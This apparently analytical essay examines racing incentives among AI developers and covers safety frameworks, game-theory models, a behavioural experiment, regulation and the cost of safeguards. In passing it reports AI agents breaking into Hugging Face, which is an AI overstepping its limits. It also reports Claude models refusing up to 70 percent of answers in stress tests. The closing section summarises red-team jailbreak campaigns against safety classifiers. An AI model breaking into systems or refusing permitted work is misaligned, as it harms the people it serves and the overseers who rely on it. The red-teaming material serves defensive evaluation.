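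The safety framework OpenAI published in April 2025 has a similar exception, which lets the company adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards on the protective side. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI said it would rewrite its safety rules, so the exception may be changed or dropped.

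OpenAI reasons that a second supplier adds little danger if anyone can already get the same ability elsewhere. This becomes a problem when every developer reasons the same way. Suppose three companies' safeguards stop 99, 95 and 60 percent of dangerous requests. Once the third company releases its model, each of the others can argue that weakening its own safeguards would make little difference, so the least careful company ends up setting the standard for all three.

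Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches a similar result in a formal model. The players compete through an activity that threatens everyone's survival if it passes an unknown threshold. In equilibrium they all choose the same level, even if some value the prize more than others, and only the most reckless player determines which levels are possible. One would expect this if the danger depends on whoever goes furthest, because a player that stops short then loses ground without making anyone safer. Adding competitors makes Polborn's players less reckless, whereas in his later paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda it makes the race riskier. The effect of the number of developers therefore depends a good deal on how a model represents the danger.

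### Calls to slow down together

If stopping alone achieves little, developers could try to slow down together. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories also warned of "a real risk" that capabilities would advance faster than people's ability to understand or control them, as quoted in 6abc's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

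The signatories wanted a way to slow down if that ever became necessary, not an immediate slowdown, according to Fortune (2026). A sentence quoted by Reece (2026) refers to "the option to buy time". Company leaders also supported the letter, so it was not a revolt of staff against their employers. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Axios reported Altman's statement that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The companies were asking for a common rule, but none of them was willing to follow it first.

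In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei went further and called for an actual slowdown. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination within the industry, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed unilaterally to the first, and Altman said OpenAI would match it. A company can let evaluators in without giving up any of its lead, though they may find problems that lead to a delay. The other two steps would slow developers directly, but they depended on cooperation from others.

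Critics think these calls protect the companies that make them. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times that the leading companies want to turn a short-term technical lead into lasting barriers for everyone else. Liu Dian of Fudan University adds that established companies can absorb the cost of audits and safety tests more easily than newcomers. The newspaper also notes that Amodei's essay appeared the day after news of Anthropic's plans for a share offering, while the company was signing contracts for tens of billions of dollars of computing. Global Times has its own interest in the dispute, because Amodei also called for continued limits on chip exports to China. But David Sacks, a former White House AI official, made much the same accusation, calling the proposal regulatory capture, in which an industry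 shapes rules for its own benefit.

How far the accusation holds depends on the rule. A fixed cost for audits burdens a small developer more than a large one. A ceiling on capability restricts the leaders first, since developers below it can keep catching up. A rule that slows everyone by the same amount preserves the companies' current order, which the leaders would presumably like. Amodei has also called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which would especially hurt followers. However, Willison quotes Anthropic's statement that it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

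A developer can also have a selfish reason to want common rules besides keeping others out. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita says such rules reduce the pressure on companies to sacrifice safety to keep up. The company would then benefit because its rivals became safer too. So evidence that a company would profit from a rule doesn't show that the rule is bad for everyone else.

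### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Axios described the developers as facing a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. In that game, an agreement not to race needs enforcement because each side would gain by breaking it. The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes this description. Its main example is the rivalry between the United States and China, but its argument also applies to two companies.

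Suppose that winning the race is worth W to one side and costs the other side the same amount. Whoever builds the powerful AI loses control of it with probability q, which costs each side D. If both sides race, each has an even chance of winning, so the possible gain and loss cancel out and each expects −qD. If neither builds, both get zero. A side that builds while the other holds back expects

(1 − q)W − qD

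This is less than zero if q is greater than W/(W + D). If a disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, the cutoff is 10 percent. When q is above the cutoff, each side would rather hold back as long as the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part. An agreement would then need a way for each side to check on the other, but it wouldn't need to punish violations. The invented example of two developers deciding whether to test for another month had this structure before their models became more useful.

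Yet holding back alone is a mistake in either game. A side that stops while its rival builds has an expected payoff of −(1 − q)W − qD, which is always worse than the −qD it would get by racing. It gives up its chance of winning without reducing the danger, because the rival's AI is just as likely to escape control.

The argument depends heavily on that last assumption. In a discussion below the essay, its author accepts that the losing side's AI might also cause a disaster. If so, each developer that stops would remove some of the danger, and stopping alone could be worthwhile if the danger were great enough.

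### An experiment with pairs of players

People may respond to a rival's restraint even when they would earn more by exploiting it. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up people recruited online and asked each to play a company developing a technology.

In each round, the two players chose at the same time between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. A player who chose Unsafe earned 2.4 units against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, while a player who chose Safe earned 1 and 0.6 respectively. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onwards had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, or the two shared it if they were level.

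At the end of the game, a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. In the 60 percent group, someone who chose Unsafe in a third of the rounds would face a 20 percent risk.

A race lasts nine rounds on average, so the rules imply the following average earnings for players who make the same choice every round.

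| Player | Rival | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

In the groups with higher risk, two players would do best if both stayed Safe. But each has a strong incentive to take a small lead, because one Unsafe move is enough to win the whole prize against a rival who is always Safe. In a nine-round race, that move raises expected earnings from 59 to about 103 in the 60 percent group, where it carries a 6.7 percent risk, and to about 99 in the 90 percent group, where it carries a 10 percent risk.

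Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions before they collected the data, and the data supported neither. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but found practically no difference. They also expected people who liked risk, as measured beforehand by a choice between gambles, to choose Unsafe more often, but found no such relationship. After seeing the first results, they added a 10 percent group, whose members chose Unsafe somewhat more often than the other two groups. The size of the maximum risk therefore seems to have made some difference, though not within the 60 to 90 percent range they had planned to study.

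The researchers also looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions that 338 players made from the second round onwards. The clearest was that players responded to their rival's choices. For a player in an average position who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after the rival had chosen Unsafe (a coefficient of 0.607 on the logarithm of the odds). That is equivalent to a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe rising to about 65 percent.

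This relationship was weaker in the type of statistical model that the researchers had registered in advance, and it narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057). That model allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout the game, so part of the apparent response may reflect which people were paired. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the figures as the effect of one move on the next, because each move depends on everything that happened before it.

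The evidence on falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker still. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one further ahead was less likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was significant only when the analysis controlled for each player's first move (p = 0.048, compared with 0.113 otherwise). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates instead suggest that those ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again.

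To explain the behaviour, the researchers simulated a population whose members tend to adopt the strategies of higher earners. Some members always choose Safe, some always choose Unsafe, and the rest start with one or the other and then copy their rival's last move. When earnings strongly influenced whose strategies members adopted, always choosing Unsafe did best at a maximum risk of 10 percent, starting Unsafe and then copying did best at 60 percent, and starting Safe and then copying did best at 90 percent. But the simulation matched the experiment best when earnings only weakly influenced whose strategies members adopted. The simulation shows that copying a rival can be a sensible strategy in this game, but it is little evidence that the participants copied for that reason.

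The experiment did not test whether greater usefulness encourages racing, because the prize was 100 units in every group. A test would have to raise the prize without changing the risk. The setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas a real disaster could destroy the rival's business as well. People playing for small sums online may behave quite differently from managers with investors and lawyers. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) ran the same game with language models instead of people and found that the models' strategies were more extreme.

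The experiment suggests that restraint can spread to some extent, since players were more likely to choose Safe after a rival had done so. But a player who always chose Safe would lose the prize to any rival who chose Unsafe even once.

### What one developer's restraint achieves

Gan calculates how much safer everyone would be if one of three developers slowed down and the other two could respond. In the main scenario, all three put half their compute into capability research and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. The table shows what happens if one developer cuts its share, and if a rule imposes the same share on all three.

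| Share of compute that one developer puts into research | Rivals' response | Probability of catastrophe | Same share for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

A developer that almost stops its research reduces the risk by 18 percentage points, which is 27 percent of the reduction the common rule would achieve. Most of this comes from the cut in the developer's own research. In Gan's model each developer adds a third of the hazard, so if the rivals had kept going at 50 percent, the probability would still have fallen to about 61 percent. The rivals' slowdown accounts for the other 4 points.

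The restrained developer finishes after 69 months and its rivals after about 20, so its chance of winning the prize falls from a third to about 1 percent. With a stake of $1 trillion and a prize of $3 trillion, as in the earlier illustration, it could expect to own about $1.04 trillion if no disaster occurred, instead of $2 trillion. Multiplying by the chance of avoiding a disaster gives about $0.45 trillion with restraint and $0.50 trillion without it, so restraint leaves the developer worse off even before counting the extra four years of waiting. The other two developers gain from the lower risk and from the loss of a competitor.

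When one developer drops out of contention, the rivals slow down because each has more to lose in a disaster. Each now has a roughly even chance of winning the prize, so it expects to own more. A month's lead over the remaining rival also matters slightly more, which is a reason to speed up, but this effect is weaker when the prize is three times the stake. The hurdle for another month of delay therefore falls from 8.3 to about 7.5 percent.

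If the prize were smaller than each developer's stake, the first effect would be stronger and the remaining two developers would speed up. So if greater usefulness mainly raises the prize, every developer becomes more willing to race, but rivals also become somewhat more likely to slow down when one withdraws.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about restraint by a single firm. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three researchers work, a firm in their model that convincingly commits to spending more on safety and moving more slowly leads its competitors to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In their own summary, the researchers claim only that commitment devices can help "in some environments".

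The two results conflict less than they seem to. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors ask whether rivals slow down, and in Gan's main scenario they do, though Gan finds the response small compared with the effect of a common rule. The models also differ in what a firm does with the resources it diverts from speed. Gan keeps safety research fixed, so a developer that slows down serves more customers. In the other model, firms divide fixed resources between speed and safety, so a firm that slows down also makes its own AI less likely to cause a disaster. Rivals then have less reason to fear losing to it. They can also do more safety work of their own, since a slower competitor is less likely to overtake them in the meantime. These differences probably explain much of the disagreement.

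Commitment is harder in practice than in the model. Gan argues that a voluntary pledge to go at the coordinated pace wouldn't hold, because each developer could gain by speeding up again. Anthropic's experience supports this. Its promise to pause was among the most explicit any developer had made, and the company removed it by publishing a new version of its policy. Rivals have little reason to slow down in response to a pledge that the developer can rewrite. A contract with penalties, or a law, would be more convincing.

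Rivals must also be able to see the restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's analysis, two firms find it harder to sustain a slower pace when a firm's internal progress stays hidden from its rival until the firm deploys it. Rivals can see that a developer is withholding a product, but not whether it is training the next model at full speed. If they suspect it is, they have no reason to reward it for the delay.

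Above the higher of Fudenberg and Koh's two cutoffs, a leader slows down for its own protection and needs no promise in return, so hidden progress matters less. But if a rival keeps racing, the danger will return once it catches up.

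## Laws, audits and agreements that would reduce the pressure

A law or an enforceable agreement can do more than a voluntary pledge, because it changes what each developer gains and loses by waiting. In the first section's inequality, a developer waits another month if the expected loss that testing prevents is larger than the forgone profit and the expected loss of market position together:

Δp × L > π + Δq × V

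Liability raises L, the developer's own loss from a failure. A rule that makes every developer wait brings Δq close to zero, because none of them gains an advantage over the others. Lost sales were only a small part of what Anthropic could lose from a delay, so a rule that stops rivals from taking advantage of the delay should have a larger effect than liability.

### A safety standard or a fixed wait

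*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) compares a safety standard with a waiting period and a tax. The preprint, which Qi calls "preliminary and incomplete", models when firms choose to release an AI system. The models of Armstrong, Gan, and Fudenberg and Koh mostly leave out this choice.

Two firms start developing an AI model at the same time. Its quality after a development time t is

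q = 1 − exp(−t)

so it rises towards 1 in smaller and smaller steps. Customers value the model at q, and it harms society by (1 − q)². The first firm to release gets 70 percent of the market and the second gets 30 percent, for example because customers don't like to switch. Both firms discount future income at 10 percent per unit of time. (The units are arbitrary.)

Without a rival, a firm would release at time 2.40, when quality reaches 0.91. If two firms both planned that date, either could raise its share from half the market to 70 percent by releasing slightly sooner, and the other could then do the same. This continues back to the time when a firm earns no more by going first with a poor model than by letting its rival go first and releasing a good one at 2.40:

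0.7 × exp(−0.1 × t) × q(t) = 0.3 × exp(−0.1 × 2.40) × 0.91

The solution is t = 0.38, when quality is only 0.32. The best date for society would be 2.64.

If customers valued every level of quality twice as much, both sides of the equation would double and the release date wouldn't change. Greater usefulness brings the release forward only if it also increases the first firm's advantage. With a split of 80 to 20 percent, for instance, the firms would release at 0.20.

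| Rule | Release date | Quality at release | Net benefit to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 0.32 | −0.59 |
| Tax equal to the harm | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| Promises that firms can't break | 2.40 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Minimum quality standard | 2.64 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| Waiting period of 0.19, with the model frozen | 0.38 | 0.17 | −1.14 |

The standard works best because a firm gains nothing by rushing if it can't sell a model below the required quality. It also lets a firm keep improving its model until the model passes. But regulators must be able to define the standard. Qi notes that the European bodies responsible for the EU AI Act's technical standards have repeatedly missed their deadlines, and that a standard nobody can define precisely may have the same effect as a simple delay.

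Qi's most surprising result is that a simple mandatory delay makes models worse. Under this rule, a firm must announce that its model is finished, stop developing it and then wait before releasing it. According to Qi, firms respond by announcing earlier, so the release date stays the same and quality falls. This result depends on the assumption that firms can't improve their models during the wait. Qi acknowledges that if they could, a waiting period would raise quality.

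The equations in Qi's appendix don't seem to support the result even for a frozen model. The wait postpones both firms' income by the same amount, so it cancels out of the comparison that determines the date. The firms should then announce at 0.38, as before, and release the same model 0.19 later. The delay would be useless if nobody examined the model in the meantime, but it wouldn't lower its quality.

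Developers can do a lot during a waiting period. Anthropic spent the four months before the general release of its Mythos-class models on stronger protections. A regulator could allow this kind of work and require new tests only when a developer changes what the model can do. It would also have to prevent developers from starting the waiting period with an unfinished model, since the wait might then have no effect.

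A more serious problem is that in Qi's model, better AI systems are always safer. Mythos was more useful than its predecessors partly because it was good at finding software flaws, which also made it more dangerous. A firm that waits for the best product won't necessarily get a safe one, so binding promises would probably do much less good than the table suggests. A real standard would have to measure safety separately from quality.

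A rule can also be unnecessary or harmful. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which developers that skip precautions move s times as fast as careful ones but risk a setback with probability p. When a large prize is close, the developers as a group do better by being careful if p is above 1 − 1/s. But developers that copy whoever earns most become careful only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s). With s at 1.5, these cutoffs are 33 and 78 percent, and regulation helps when p is between them. Above 78 percent, developers are careful without regulation, and below 33 percent, they lose more from regulation than from the setbacks it prevents.

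This calculation counts only what the developers earn, so it would allow risks that are unacceptable to everyone else. The behavioural experiment in the previous section also gives a reason to doubt the upper cutoff. It used the same speed advantage, but players were about as reckless at a maximum risk of 90 percent as at 60 percent.

### Making failures more expensive

Liability can't cost a developer more than the company is worth, so it does little to prevent the largest disasters. A tax at the time of release avoids this problem because the developer pays while it still has money. In Qi's example, the tax closes 54 percent of the gap between the outcome with no rule and the best possible outcome. The rest remains because the first firm to release still gets 70 percent of the market. To set the tax, officials would also have to put a price on the danger of a model nobody has used yet,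 which is hardest for the rare disasters that liability fails to cover.

Fines for breaking safety rules have to be large compared with the prize for winning, not just with current income, because a fine that would ruin an ordinary business may hardly matter to a developer that expects to dominate its market. In an example from Han and colleagues, a developer caught skipping precautions loses that round's income of 4 units, while the prize is 10,000 units. The chance of getting caught doesn't change either cutoff.

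### Limits on speed, and audits

Gan's common rule, which limits how much compute each developer may use for capability research, would lengthen development from 18 months to 69, probably far more than any government would impose. Gan also calculates that a rule delaying developers by at most 12 months would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 47 percent, a drop of 28 percentage points compared with 69 under the full rule. Compliance has to be verifiable, because a developer that secretly exceeded the limit would gain ground on all its rivals at once.

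Audits can raise L if a developer that ignores an auditor's warning is easier to sue. They may also raise Δp by directing a month of testing at faults that staff had missed. But they don't change what a developer gains by being early. Gan models this by requiring every developer to spend more compute on safety research. When the share rises from 5 to 25 percent, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 54 percent, even though developers also increase capability research from 50 to 75 percent of compute. Adding a common limit on speed would reduce the probability to 4 percent.

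This response is exaggerated, because 75 and 25 percent add up to all of the compute and leave none for customers. Gan's model leaves out developers' income from customers, which Anthropic and OpenAI would certainly mind losing. The direction of the response is still plausible. In another calculation, where safety research becomes a quarter more productive, developers speed up enough to lose about a quarter of the gain in safety. Audits can therefore make a race considerably safer without slowing it down.

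### Fewer developers or more competition

In a smaller industry, a developer has fewer rivals to fear and bears a larger share of the danger it creates. In Gan's figures, the effect is strong when the size of the prize and each developer's stake stay the same.

| Developers | Hurdle per month | Compute for capability research | Duration | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
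| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The table assumes that the number of developers doesn't change how dangerous the industry as a whole is at a given speed. If each additional developer adds its own danger, individual developers may do less research as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. Qi's equation gives a similar result. If a third firm joins and the two that come later split the remaining 30 percent of the market, the release date moves from 0.38 to 0.17.

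Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety to speed. They also find that giving each firm more money or compute always makes AGI (AI that can do a wide range of cognitive work at least as well as people) arrive sooner, but doesn't always make it more dangerous. When the number of firms is below a critical level, reaching AGI is still worth something to a firm on average, and extra resources reduce the risk of disaster because firms spend enough of them on safety. Once the number of firms passes that level, extra resources increase the risk. A limit on chips could therefore make disaster more likely in an industry with few developers. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

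They also suggest a publicly funded developer that puts safety before speed. Its private rivals would have less reason to cut corners to beat it, as they would if one of them convincingly committed to caution. But it would still be another competitor. It would probably help only if it was close enough to the frontier to affect the others' plans, and if later governments didn't tell it to hurry.

These results conflict with the usual case for competition, which is that it lowers prices, encourages new products and prevents a few companies from becoming too powerful. Competition can also make products safer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead to considerable investment in preventing many kinds of accident, because safety is hard to separate from product quality. The paper makes an exception for catastrophic risks, which it argues frontier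 developers neglect. Polborn's earlier model, in which more competitors make everyone less reckless, is another reason not to break up or merge companies based on these calculations alone.

Competition policy could also reduce the pressure by making an early lead less valuable. If business customers could easily move their data and software from one developer's model to another's, the first to release would keep less of the market. In Gan's main scenario, halving the effect of a head start on the chance of winning reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent, slightly more than removing one of the three developers does. In Qi's example, reducing the first firm's share from 70 to 60 percent moves the release date from 0.38 to 0.72. Customers would benefit too, because they could always choose the best or cheapest model.

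Antitrust law may prevent developers from agreeing among themselves to slow down, since competitors that jointly delay their products resemble a cartel. Gan cites guidance from the US Department of Justice that applies a "rule of reason" to qualifying research ventures and work on standards, which means weighing the benefits of cooperation against the harm to competition. Gan thinks the law could treat agreements on safety standards and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless. Delaying research can also delay products, so the distinction may be hard to apply. A legal requirement would be safer for developers than a private agreement, because they would be obeying the government rather than coordinating with each other.

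### Publishing research findings

If every developer immediately published everything it learned about making models more capable, none could get ahead of the others, so Δq in the inequality would be zero. Each developer's research would also move all of them forward, so each would take all of the added danger into account. Gan shows that developers would then choose the same slow pace as under a common rule, without anyone limiting their speed.

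In reality, a developer that published six months late would still have a six-month lead. Gan also mentions research that developers keep private and foreign rivals that could read the findings without publishing their own. The model also leaves out the problems that few investors would pay for research that competitors get for free, and that published methods for building better hacking systems could help criminals.

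Partial publication may even make the race faster. Qi considers a slower firm that gives its model away because it earns its money elsewhere, as Meta did with Llama. The leading firm expects free alternatives to reduce the value of its position, so it releases sooner to profit before that happens.

### What current rules can delay

Among Western laws, the EU AI Act gives regulators the most power over model releases. A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations must run adversarial evaluations, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, and must report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of its previous year's worldwide revenue. Developers don't need the Commission's approval before a release, so the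 Act mostly delays models indirectly, when a company does more testing to avoid trouble later. The company could also release the model outside the EU first.

Anthropic had revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025, so its maximum fine in 2026 was about $140 million. That is less than $350 million, the lower estimate of what it would lose by delaying a model for a month. If its sales in the last quarter of 2026 match those in the third, the maximum for 2027 will be about $1.5 billion. A fine of that size would matter somewhat compared with lost sales, but much less compared with a market position worth hundreds of billions.

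American states mainly require disclosure. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety requirements on frontier developers. Its successor, SB 53, requires developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, but they write these frameworks themselves and can change them. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on published frameworks and requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Neither law makes developers wait for official approval, but both could still discourage hasty releases, because a company that broke its own published rules would be easier to sue or embarrass.

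The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law yet. The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that the bill would stop states from adding their own requirements for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. On 19 November one of its sponsors proposed letting stricter state laws stand. This matters for release decisions because a weak national rule that overrode state laws could block stronger standards that some states might adopt. In Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, a Republican state legislator from Utah objects to even a three-year ban on state rules, calling three years "a lifetime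 in AI".

The federal government has pressured the states without passing a new law. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the department. The privacy group EPIC said the new version removed many important testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

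The November 2026 elections may change this. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that members of both parties support mandatory risk frameworks for frontier developers. The law firm considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain because the president is still a Republican. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) suggests that states may act faster than Congress.

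For now, the main national arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. (The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence".) IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap as reliance on tech firms* describes it as a one-page document that creates no enforceable federal requirements. Each company promises internal controls on its models, a team to check those controls, an independent auditor and a board committee to follow up on problems.

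CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January 2027. They only "aim" to have the board committees meet by then.

A board could decide to hold back a model because of an auditor's report, but the accord doesn't require it to, and the companies don't have to publish the results. Gan concludes that the accord can reduce risk through better safety work but won't slow the race, because each developer still gains as much from speed. Turning the accord's four promises into law would make them binding but wouldn't change what developers gain from speed. The law would help more if it also barred companies from releasing a model until an independent auditor had confirmed that it met a common standard. A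 developer that delayed a release to fix a fault would then lose less ground, because a rival with a similar fault would also have to wait.

Since August 2023, China has required generative AI services to complete a filing and pass a security assessment before release. Qi describes this as the only functioning system of its kind. It applies to services for the public, so a developer can still use a model internally while it waits for approval.

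### Rivalry with China

American officials often argue that domestic AI rules would help China. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called Chinese models dangerous and said the best defence against them was for American developers to stay ahead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. President Trump said he was open to reasonable regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value" (quoted in Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*).

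A rule's effect on the American lead depends on what it limits. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models, many of them Chinese, are about four months behind the best closed ones. If every American developer had to test each finished model for an extra month, its products would come out a month later, and the lead in released products would shrink by a quarter. The loss wouldn't grow with each release, because developers could train the next model and use the current one internally during the tests. A rule that halved the speed of American research would reduce the lead much more. If Chinese developers continued at their present speed, it would eliminate a four-month lead in eight months. But they might slow down too, to the extent that they learn from American models.

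The objection is therefore fairly weak against a short safety test before general release and much stronger against a long limit on research that binds only one country. American developers would still lose some sales abroad because of a test, and a Chinese model released during the wait might win customers who don't come back.

Some formal models give little reason to expect countries to hold back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that a catastrophe would hurt both sides whoever caused it. The loss therefore cancels out when each side compares leading with following, and however large it is, it gives neither side a reason to let the other go first. A model published by RAND also suggests that countries' incentives will continue to favour faster development. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is each country's best choice, partly because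 racing makes the opponent more likely to race too. In the first model, the loss cancels out only if the danger is the same whoever leads, and a slower, more careful leader might reduce that danger.

An agreement with China would make strict domestic rules less of a disadvantage, but the two governments have not agreed on any limit on releases or research. In September 2026 they decided to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, which was still not operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The governments also planned to discuss ways to test advanced systems. If both accepted the same tests, they would have the start of a common standard.

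When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this agreement doesn't appear in any written statement from the meeting, and that Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

The United States is also trying to lengthen its lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips, and it tightened the rules again on 16 November. A longer lead would give American developers more time for safety tests. But they would use that time only if something also reduced the competition among them, because a developer that waits still loses customers to its American rivals first.

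## Techniques that would reduce the pressure

Technical work can change how much a developer loses by delaying a release and how much safer the delay makes the model, while laws and agreements mostly change what the developer gains by being early. A developer loses fewer sales to a safeguard that rarely interrupts customers, and a test that takes a week instead of a month gives rivals less chance to get ahead. But developers can also use these improvements to release models faster.

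### What safeguards cost

The alignment tax, or safety tax, is the money, time or usefulness that developers give up to make a model safer. Different studies measure different parts of it. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax narrowly, as any drop in a model's score on reasoning tests after safety training. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) measures how much harder safety becomes as a model improves. In its economic model, safety falls by θ percent when performance rises by 1 percent and spending on safety stays the same. If θ were 0.5, doubling performance would lower safety by about 29 percent unless the developer spent more on it.

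Safety training doesn't always make a model worse at its work. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) tested 26 models on questions about culture and found that safety training added refusals without making the remaining answers less accurate. Model size didn't predict how large this effect was, so the problem may not disappear as models grow. Safety training may harm performance more in models that reason at length. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites one study in which safety training disrupted these models' reasoning, and another in which training on shorter reasoning gave a better balance. Some designs improve both safety and performance. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of models that write out their reasoning, which perform better and are easier to oversee. The survey *EvalSafetyGap*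 (2026) recommends measuring safety and usefulness together rather than assuming a tradeoff between them.

A model that refuses too much can lose most of its value. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the time in tests of whether they made up facts. Both companies described these as artificial stress tests, but few customers would pay for an assistant that declined to answer that often.

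Anthropic uses classifiers, which are separate, smaller models, to block conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version, described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), made Claude refuse an extra 0.38 percent of a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations and added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version that reduced the refusals to 0.05 percent of traffic.

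They did this partly by checking conversations in two stages. The first stage covers every exchange and takes very little computation, because it applies a simple formula to numbers the model already computes while writing its answer. It passes suspicious exchanges to a classifier that takes more computation. A false alarm at the first stage therefore uses some computing time but doesn't interrupt the customer.

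The new system costs a fortieth as much to run as an intermediate version, which cost about 50 percent more than the first version. If the first version's overhead is still a fair guide, the new classifiers add roughly 1 percent to the cost of running a model. For a developer that spends $1 billion a month on serving customers, the monthly cost of the classifiers would fall from $237 million to about $9 million. These estimates are rough because the comparisons involve different models. The classifiers cover only one group of dangers.

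Developers are more likely to adopt a technique that has few drawbacks for them. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) counts both any loss of capability and the difficulty of fitting a technique into existing training as part of the alignment tax.

### Faster tests

Developers also have to test their safeguards, which takes time that rivals can use. Cunningham and colleagues automated part of this work. They offered people rewards for finding an attack that would make the protected model answer eight questions about weapons, and used language models to write a marking scheme for each question and grade the answers. An attack counted as a serious weakness if it worked on more than five questions, with answers that scored at least half as high as an unprotected model's.

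Attackers sent 695,000 queries to the first version and found 13 serious weaknesses, or about one for every 53,000 queries. They found two in 226,000 queries to an improved version, or one for every 113,000. Grading all of these by hand would have been impractical.

Better safeguards can take longer to test because their faults are harder to find. Against the first version, attackers needed 27 hours on average to find a method that worked on all eight questions. They found only one such method against the improved version, and it took 100 hours. A developer that had stopped after 50 hours might have concluded that no such method existed. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks on the final system, nobody got all eight answers in full detail. However, experts outside the reward programme had used automated tools to break an earlier two-stage version, so automation helps attackers as well.

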